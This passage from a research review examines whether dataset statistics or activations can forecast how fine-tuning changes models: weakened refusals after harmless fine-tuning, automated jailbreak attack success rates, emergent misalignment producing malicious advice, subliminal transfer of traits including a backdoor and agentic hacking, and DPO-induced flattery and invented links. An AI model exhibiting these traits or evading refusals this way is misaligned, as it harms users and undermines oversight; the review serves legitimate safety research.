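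| Quality or difficulty scores against random choice | Diddee and Ippolito; Xia and colleagues; Pandia and colleagues; Ivison and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and OLMo, 7–8B | No consistent advantage | New training runs from the same pools |
| Scores of smaller fine-tuned models | Anugraha and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | Five families, 0.5–8B | They reduced the error in most tests | New languages and one new collection |
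| Data features with a probe run | Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 0.5B | It had the lowest error on all three, after refitting | New runs only |

One sound counterexample is enough to show that a correlation isn't universal, and the table includes counterexamples for both perplexity and quality ratings. But we can't use the table to estimate how often a correlation would hold for a new model. The studies use different versions of each statistic and measure different outcomes, and many share datasets such as Alpaca, so they are not independent replications. Often, only one group has tested a correlation marked "yes". Researchers are also less likely to publish a statistic that predicted nothing.

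The larger gap, shown in the last column, is that none of these studies fitted a predictor on some model families and then used it unchanged to forecast how a new family would perform after training on a new dataset. Only Anugraha and colleagues forecast ordinary performance on a separate collection of data, and they had fitted their predictor to results from the same translation models.

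## Can data statistics predict when harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals?

Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance but also make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Since 2024, several groups have tried to predict this from the data. One score picked out the riskiest examples in three datasets, but nobody has shown that a statistic can forecast the loss of refusals for a new dataset. Training settings can also matter as much as some of the proposed statistics.

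### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca. A GPT-4 judge then rated 31.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behavior to the training data lowered the rate to about 20%, still higher than the original model's. Refusals also weakened when the training data was Dolly and when the model was Llama 2 7B Chat.

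Newer models have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination. In every case, the models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests afterward. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after training on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, although harmful data did more damage. These models are all small, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

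Fine-tuning on some harmless datasets barely weakens refusals. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that a model gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of harmful requests after training on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, but to only 0.2% after training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset. A good predictor would have to distinguish between such datasets.

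### Closeness to known harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. They removed malicious prompts and safety training examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then scored the remaining examples by how close they were to a few openly harmful ones, comparing either activations or gradients. An example gets a high gradient score if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as harmful answers do, and a low score if it would push them in the same direction as refusals.

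To test the scores, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time, with five random seeds, and gave it 520 harmful requests. A GPT-3.5 judge gave none of the original model's answers the top score for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the top score after fine-tuning on examples chosen by the gradient score or at random.

| Dataset | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples | Highest-scoring examples |
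|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.8 | 13.0 | 66.5 |
| Dolly | 17.5 | 8.2 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K | 19.4 | 41.0 | 53.4 |

The highest-scoring examples did the most damage in all three datasets. The score was less reliable at the low end, since the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than random ones. Results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the highest-scoring Dolly examples.

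A simpler gradient score, without the comparison with refusals, had failed. On Dolly, its lowest-scoring examples led to a rate of 47.9% and its highest-scoring ones to 4.9%, the reverse of what it should have predicted. The researchers present the comparison as the remedy, but they tested it on the same two datasets, so the result on GSM8K is better evidence that the final score works on other data. The activation score failed on GSM8K, where its highest-scoring examples led to a rate of 18.3% and its lowest-scoring ones to 47.3%.

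The gradient ranking also worked on other models, but its effect was smaller. The highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised the rate 54 points more than random examples did in the model that scored them. The difference was 33 points in Llama 2 13B, 17 in Llama 3 8B and 15 in Gemma 7B.

Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics problems. To check whether format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca prompts as lists, and the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that training on lists may teach the model to begin with something other than a refusal. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient score also separated riskier from safer examples within GSM8K, where every example is a mathematics problem.

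Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that the high-scoring examples weaken refusals because they are so similar to each other. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from one cluster of similar Alpaca examples led to more harmful answers than fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples (56.3% against 40.7%), and a Dolly cluster gave a similar result. But they chose the Alpaca cluster because it contained lists, and the published examples from the Dolly cluster also have list-like answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of format.

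These tests compare extreme groups of 100 examples, so they don't show what a developer would want to know, which is whether a dataset's average score predicts the result of training on all of it. The closest evidence is a comparison of three kinds of data. The average gradient similarity to harmful examples was about −0.04 for random examples, 0.01 for GSM8K and 0.05 for lists. Training on random examples led to a rate of 13.0%, compared with 41.0% for random GSM8K examples and 39.4% for a random sample of Alpaca lists. Both kinds of data with higher similarity than the random examples also had higher rates, but three points are too few to show that average similarity predicts the rate.

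### Thirteen statistics and six datasets

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) compared whole datasets in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six: Alpaca, three small collections on engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two collections of openly harmful requests with compliant answers. They then ran three automated attacks, which search for wording that gets past a model's refusals, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

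The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model. The rate rose to 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the harmful datasets, but only to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on the four harmless ones. The published percentages are consistent with 80 requests per attack, or 240 in total. If so, harmless fine-tuning led to only three to seven more successful attacks, which could easily be chance.

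Pandey and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the success rate and 13 statistics. The table shows the six they found significant, along with the similarity between prompts and responses.

| Statistic | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.71 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.71 |
| Response toxicity | 0.70 |
| Type-token ratio of prompts | 0.61 |
| Positive sentiment in prompts | −0.66 |
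| Type-token ratio of responses | −0.71 |
| Similarity between prompt and response | 0.04 |

The paper gives a correlation of 0.71 for response length, with a p-value of 0.0009. That p-value is correct for 18 independent points, probably six datasets times three attacks. But the three attacks on each model share the same training data, so there are only six independent points. With six points, the p-value is about 0.11, and none of the 13 statistics would be significant.

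The correlations may also reflect only the difference between harmful and harmless data. Suppose a statistic ranks the two harmful datasets highest, in the right order, and ranks the other four at random. Its expected Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.71$$

where 10 is the average sum of squared rank differences among four randomly ordered datasets. A statistic could therefore match the highest correlations in the table without predicting anything about harmless data. Toxicity seems to be such a statistic. Alpaca's responses had more than five times the average toxicity score of the legal dataset's, but the model trained on legal data was slightly more vulnerable.

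The paper also includes a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a statistic's effect acts through how far the model's activations shift between checkpoints. For prompt toxicity, the estimated total effect was 0.88, of which 0.82 acted through these shifts.

This estimate is probably confounded, because the harmful datasets contain toxic language and also directly train the model to comply. The choice of statistics is also puzzling. The stated criterion for including them was significance, but the results include prompt length, which was not significant (correlation −0.25), and omit response length.

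### Similarity to the original safety data

The damage might depend on how the model learned to refuse. Hsiung and colleagues tested whether refusals are more fragile when the original safety data resemble the later fine-tuning data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own models to refuse, using 52,000 UltraChat conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts and safe responses.

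*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares models whose safety training data differed in its similarity to the data later used for fine-tuning. For each fine-tuning dataset, the researchers selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, taking either those with activations most similar to the dataset's, those with the least similar activations, or a random set. They trained a model on each selection, then fine-tuned it on the dataset. The harmless datasets were Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The researchers used a classifier to measure the share of harmful answers. A later version of the paper gives results for five base models from three families.

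Across 18 comparisons on the harmless datasets, the model with the most similar safety data always gave more harmful answers than the one with the least similar, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Chance could explain many of the individual differences, but it is less likely to explain why all 18 go in the same direction.

However, the models often differed before the harmless fine-tuning began. The next table shows how much higher the rate of harmful answers was for the models with the most similar safety data, in percentage points averaged over the two harmless datasets.

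| Base model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.4 |

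The average gap was already 3.9 points before fine-tuning, so well over half of the final gap may be unrelated to how durable the refusals were. This estimate is approximate because the published starting scores are averages over models prepared for four fine-tuning datasets, and two of those are not among the harmless datasets discussed here. Even so, the evidence for the effect is fairly strong only for Llama 2 7B and much weaker for the other models.

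The amount of safety data made a larger difference. When Llama 2 7B had 5,000 random safety examples instead of 1,000, its rate of harmful answers after training on Alpaca fell from 56.3% to 41.3%.

The experiment also keeps the fine-tuning data fixed and varies the safety data, whereas a developer usually has one model and must choose among several fine-tuning datasets. Hsiung and colleagues chose Alpaca as a dataset similar to the safety data and SAMSum as a dissimilar one, so under their hypothesis Alpaca should do more damage. It did so in three of the five models trained on all the safety data. That is about what guessing would achieve, although the two datasets also differ in size and subject.

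Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern across three datasets. ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset and did the least damage. They measured similarity differently, and the safety dataset was not necessarily one the model had learned from. They point out that all three similarities were close to zero, so similarity alone probably doesn't explain why ORCA was safer.

### Training settings and random variation

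Training settings affect refusals as well as ordinary performance. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly and reduced its rate of unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.6% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings. The adjustments left the model about as good at following instructions.

They counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, which can exaggerate the damage. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the same kind of check counted 94.6% of answers as unsafe, while the GPT-3.5 judge gave only 71.0% the top score for harmfulness.

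The 11-point reduction is larger than the average effect of similarity to the safety data, but much smaller than the difference between high-scoring and random examples on Alpaca. But He and colleagues mostly used one set of training settings, and they noticed that smaller batches tended to do more damage. Qi and colleagues had already found more damage with smaller batches and with higher learning rates. It is unknown how well the gradient score would work under gentler settings, such as larger batches or lower learning rates.

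The number of passes over the data has a less consistent effect. Qi and colleagues found that more passes did not necessarily do more damage, while Fraser and colleagues found that the damage either increased or stayed level with more passes. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run when its loss fell to 1.3. This might have ended some runs early, which could help explain why their harmless datasets had so little effect.

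Random variation between runs also limits any forecast. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly for four passes with five random seeds, and the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. That was the most extreme case, but it means that a difference of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence about their data.

The data still matter. Fine-tuning did far less damage when Fraser and colleagues kept the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the model's own. Perplexity under the base model is an obvious candidate predictor, because a model usually assigns high probability to its own answers. It is not among the 13 statistics in *Accidental Vulnerability* or the similarity scores in the other two studies.

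### Would a content filter have caught the data?

A good enough content filter can help with openly harmful data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 harmful training examples. The tools flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers, while a GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples. A stronger filter would probably have caught the two datasets responsible for most of the correlations in *Accidental Vulnerability*.

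Filtering for harmful content would not have helped with Alpaca, Dolly or GSM8K, which weaken refusals but contain little that a filter should flag. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) warns that harmless examples can escape toxicity detection entirely. The examples that He and colleagues ranked had already passed a keyword filter.

Filtering by format would be a crude alternative because it would discard many useful lists and mathematics problems. Researchers also disagree about which formats are risky. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a score based on activations and found the most risk in open-ended questions, which tended to have longer answers.

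Selecting examples by individual scores could preserve more of the useful data. When He and colleagues trained on the 100 GSM8K examples with the lowest gradient scores instead of 100 random ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 41.0% to 19.4%, while accuracy on mathematics fell only from 21.0% to 19.2%. The safety improvement is promising but uncertain, because each condition had five runs and the harmful-answer rates had standard deviations of 16 to 18 points.

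## Can a model's activations show in advance how data will change its character?

Besides changing how often a model refuses, fine-tuning can give it a favorite animal or president, or make it offer malicious advice in ordinary conversation, even when the training data contain nothing on those subjects. Since 2025, researchers have tried to forecast such changes from the base model's activations. Activations help identify which traits a model can pick up and which questions will bring out bad behavior, but the evidence that they can forecast how much a new dataset will change a model is much weaker.

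### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialized in programming. They sampled many answers to each of 24 general questions, and an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmlessness. The table shows average scores for five of the questions.

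| Subject of the question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wishes for | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Making a quick buck | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Feeling bored | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| A dinner party | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The damage was uneven. Scores for the question about wishes had a standard deviation of 32 points, which suggests that many answers were still harmless while some were very harmful. Scores also varied with the format of the answer. Answers to the question about making a quick buck scored 96.6 in JSON and 73.7 in a template.

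Training data can cause misalignment even when it doesn't look harmful. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, passes a trait from one model to another through data that contain no reference to it. These data show nothing as visible as the flaws in insecure code, which a careful reader could notice.

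In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure. They told a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining examples. For many animals, the student began to name the teacher's favorite animal as its favorite too.

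In an example from *From Data to Behavior*, the numbers a model generates show little sign of the preference it was given. An ordinary model extended the list 195, 323, 338 with 355, 374, 393, and a model told to love pandas extended it with 343, 358, 373.

More serious traits can also pass between models this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack when acting as an agent both transferred, although the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

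In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits did not transfer between models that started from different random weights. The same file of numbers could therefore give one model a preference for pandas and leave another unchanged, so no statistic computed from the text alone could predict both outcomes.

Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behavior in a particular direction. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes, in a way specific to that model. When a copy of the teacher learns to reproduce those numbers, it learns a similar vector and so also comes to love cats. In another model, the same changes in the numbers may not correspond to anything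 in particular.

Their interventions support this account. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of its preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise found that a vector added to the teacher partly reappeared in the same layers of the student.

### How much depends on sharing a base model?

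Later experiments show that a shared base model is not strictly necessary for transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. In the table, transfer is clear if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

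| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was usually much weaker. The largest cross-model effects in Pythia often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

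Tang and colleagues also found that a simple statistic of the text can account for much of the transfer. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any meaningful order. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

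To predict a model's behavior from number frequencies, a developer needs measurements from the model that will be trained. The frequencies alone don't show whether the numbers correspond to elephants or dogs, and the same frequencies affect different student models differently. Even two checkpoints of one Pythia model can respond very differently to the same data.

### Which traits can a model pick up?

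For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations with and without the instruction to love that animal. They added this difference to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, and recorded how often the model then named the animal as its favorite. In Qwen2.5-7B, this rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a student named the animal after fine-tuning. With 16 animals, the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

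Adding the vector never made the model choose raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred to the student. The vector did work for peacocks. They seemed to be an exception when the student did not learn the preference in two passes over the data, but it did learn it in ten.

However, Blank and colleagues used the instruction they had given the teacher to calculate the vector. A developer who downloads a file of numbers doesn't know which trait the teacher had, such as a love of peacocks or hatred of a political party. The method can show how vulnerable a model is to a named trait, but not which trait a dataset contains. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports an unsupervised method for identifying and preventing subliminal transfer, which would avoid this problem. In its tests, transfer also varied widely by trait. When the training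 task was to summarize texts, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The training recipe adds more uncertainty. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, and not with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate.

### Persona vectors and the projection difference

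A developer who worries about a particular trait can measure it directly with persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The researcher writes pairs of contrasting prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it, and has the model answer questions under both. An LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behavior. The researcher then averages the model's activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each type and subtracts:

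$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average for answers that do not.

To score a dataset, one measures how far its answers lie along this direction compared with the answers the base model would have given. For prompts *x*, training answers *y* and the base model's own answers *y′*, the projection difference is

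$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where *a* is the average activation over an answer. Suppose there are only two activations and the persona vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the training answers average (2, 3) and the model's own answers average (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2). The projection difference is then 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.

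Comparing with the model's own answers matters because prompts also affect activations. Questions about crime might score high for malice even when every answer is responsible. The comparison removes much of that effect, but it requires the base model to answer all the prompts or a sample of them.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for three traits: evil, sycophancy and making up facts. Datasets with larger projection differences tended to produce models that showed more of the trait. The researchers had chosen or built these datasets, so the correlation doesn't show how well a fixed rule would forecast the effect of a new supplier's data.

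The method also requires the developer to name the trait in advance, so a developer who had not thought of dishonesty would have no vector for it. Checking many traits would help, and a shift in one trait may give some warning of a shift in a related one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference for one color also increased students' preferences for similar colors.

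A vector extracted from an early version of a model can be good enough to steer later versions and still rank datasets badly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining could steer the finished model, but the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. If activations varied equally in all directions, scores computed with the two vectors would also correlate at only about 0.3.

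### Adding the data's average activation to the untrained model

*From Data to Behavior* proposes a method that does not require a vector for the trait. The researchers run the training examples through the base model, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them at every layer. They then ask the untrained model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, and add the average to its activations as it answers:

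$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

Here *a* is the activation at layer *l*, *h* is the dataset's average activation at that layer, and the scaling factor *α* sets how strongly to add *h*. If adding *h* makes the model name pandas more often, the method predicts that training on the data will too.

The researchers tested this on four datasets written by models with a hidden preference, after filtering out visible references to that preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

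| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a small fraction of the increase. For New York, it predicted a small increase, but the rate collapsed. It also predicted far too little for pandas on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, at 23.2% when the result was 63.4%.

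The sharp drop in mentions of New York probably came from something the biased and ordinary datasets shared, such as their short answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data led to slightly more mentions of New York than the ordinary data did. The method failed to predict the drop for the ordinary data as well.

### How far is this a forecast?

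The scaling factor makes the successes hard to interpret. The researchers tried values between 0 and 8 and used what they call the best result. If "best" meant closest to the true outcome, the method would be using the answer it is supposed to predict. An appendix instead describes choosing the largest factor that brings out the trait as much as possible while keeping the text coherent.

Even under that description, the choice biases predictions toward an increase. A factor of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so a search for the strongest expression of the trait cannot return a rate below the starting one, and it could not predict a fall like New York's. The paper also treats predicted changes below a threshold as no prediction, and the threshold differs between models and tasks.

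The predicted rate depends a lot on the factor. With an average taken from 128 of the Reagan examples, it was 18.2% with a factor of 1 and 20.0% with a factor of 2. It fell to 11.6% with a factor of 3, when the model was starting to produce nonsense. No factor tested gave a rate near 98.4%.

The average activation seems to contain information about Reagan. Adding it in small amounts raised the rate above 9.4%, and subtracting it lowered the rate, even when the average came from only four examples. But every example in the dataset came from a model told to love Reagan. If only one in a hundred had, the average would contain far less of this information.

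The safety predictions were weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on two sets of harmless instructions from He et al.'s data and two sets of code, then measured how often attack prompts produced unsafe answers. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Training data | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Other harmless instructions | 52.10% | 44.85% |
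| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

These predictions have a root-mean-square error of 4.7 points, the same as always predicting no change would give. The method ranked the datasets correctly within each pair, but it predicted more damage from the instructions than from the code, when the code did more.

For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average with a factor of 2 raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did (47.25%). This suggests that disturbing the activations weakened the model's defenses regardless of what the data contained. For the other instructions, adding the average raised the rate to 52.1% while subtracting it had almost no effect, so the content of the data may have mattered there.

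A fairer test would be to choose the scaling factor and threshold on some datasets, then apply them unchanged to others. It would also include data that lower the rate of a behavior.

### Which prompts will bring out emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others, and activations can partly predict which ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They tested the models on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a malicious answer.

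The researchers measured each prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the base model's activation at the prompt's last token and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more malicious answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern did not simply reflect which prompts already invited malicious answers.

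The correlation for individual prompts is probably much weaker. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts. If that variation is independent from prompt to prompt and *r* is the correlation for single prompts, the correlation between averages of 20 is about

$$r_{\text{bin}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}}$$

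An *r* of −0.23 would be enough to give −0.73. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

Part of the relation may come from how open-ended the prompts are. A request for advice leaves more room for a malicious answer than a request for a translation. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. This was not true of the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

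The larger limitation for a developer is that the distance ranks prompts for one fine-tuned model, not datasets. Because the main calculation uses only the training prompts and not the answers, the same medical questions with correct answers would give exactly the same distances. A developer can therefore use the distance to decide where to look for damage from bad data, but not to determine whether the data are bad.

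Other experiments by Li and colleagues raise doubts about screening data with a single "evil" direction. They instructed models to be malicious without fine-tuning them, and the correlation between malice and distance was close to zero (an average of −0.08 over four models). On the same prompts, the correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Persona vectors are also extracted by instructing models, so they may capture a general shift toward malice but miss how much it varies across prompts after fine-tuning.

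The direction of misalignment also differed between datasets. Li and colleagues computed it from the activations of fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from them raised the rate to 15.3%.

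Zhang and colleagues tried to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning from the activations of Qwen2.5 models before fine-tuning. They projected the activations for each question onto 150 random directions and fitted a regression to the scores. On questions left out of the fit, R-squared was between 0.22 and 0.52. In the best case, the error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average.

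This forecast is weaker than it may seem, because the regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on the other questions. A developer would need to train the model and test it on hundreds of questions before the regression could predict the rest. The method could save some testing, but not the training run.

The same study shows why the data alone cannot determine the outcome. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on one set of risky financial advice with different learning rates and schedules. Runs that reached a lower training loss were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the alignment score on 320 questions about harm.

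### Response length as a hidden cause

Length can mislead researchers about a model's character, as it can about quality. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning it on risky and then safe answers to the same financial questions. At first the realignment looked strong, because about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment and further training on risky advice did not bring it back.

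Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to match the risky ones in length, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, so it had depended more on the length of the safe answers than on their safety. With the rewritten answers, the realigned model could also become misaligned again.

The experiment used one model and mainly one dataset, though it did reproduce emergent misalignment itself. It gives reason for caution about forecasts based on activations, which can reflect length and format as well as character. If malicious training answers are shorter than the base model's answers, a projection difference could partly reflect length. Researchers could check this by comparing datasets with matched lengths. They should also match formats, because misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and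 colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model that would mark the start of misalignment. An earlier study had reported a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior and did not recur in later rounds of training.

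Models with emergent misalignment showed little sign of it on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because they mainly give bad answers to innocent questions. The attack prompts in *From Data to Behavior* may therefore be a poor test of whether a method can predict the effects of training on insecure code.

### Screening real post-training data

Most of these datasets were built to cause a problem, but in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) screened the preference data in Dolci, a public dataset for training assistants. Each prompt in this data has a chosen and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

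Before training Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that distinguished the two sides. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a refusal or a table.

The screening has three main steps:

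1. Group features that tend to be active together, and group answer pairs on similar subjects.
2. For each pair, score a feature +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over each group of features.
3. Compare the average score within a subject with the average over the rest of the dataset.

Suppose the score for refusal features is −0.20 on pairs about dangerous requests and 0.05 on the other pairs. The difference of −0.25 suggests that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the score on the other pairs removes the effect of general tendencies, such as chosen answers being longer and so containing more features.

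Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and measured how the features in its answers had changed. The predicted changes accounted for most of the variation in the actual ones (R-squared of 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicted changes on particular kinds of prompt, had an R-squared of 0.58. Some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

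These figures measure how well the method ranks concepts within one dataset. Each point is a group of features rather than a dataset, and the test prompts came from Dolci. A high R-squared therefore doesn't show that the method could identify the most dangerous of ten datasets.

The screening flagged examples that rewarded answers to unsafe requests, and the trained model was indeed less likely to refuse them. The same happened in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The training also made models refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

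The screening also flagged examples that rewarded questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, links to sensitive resources (almost always invented) and flattery in answers about physics. All four behaviors increased after training. But Bhalla and colleagues selected these as some of the most striking cases, and do not report how many other predictions failed.

Acting on the warnings worked best for refusals. Bhalla and colleagues changed the training objective to reward compliance with unsafe requests less. The model then refused more harmful requests and kept much of the accuracy gain from DPO. Of the four narrower behaviors, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Removing the flagged fan fiction did not stop the model from producing more of it, perhaps because screening had identified the behavior correctly but missed some of the examples that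 teach it.

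## Can people or language models foresee side effects by reading the data?

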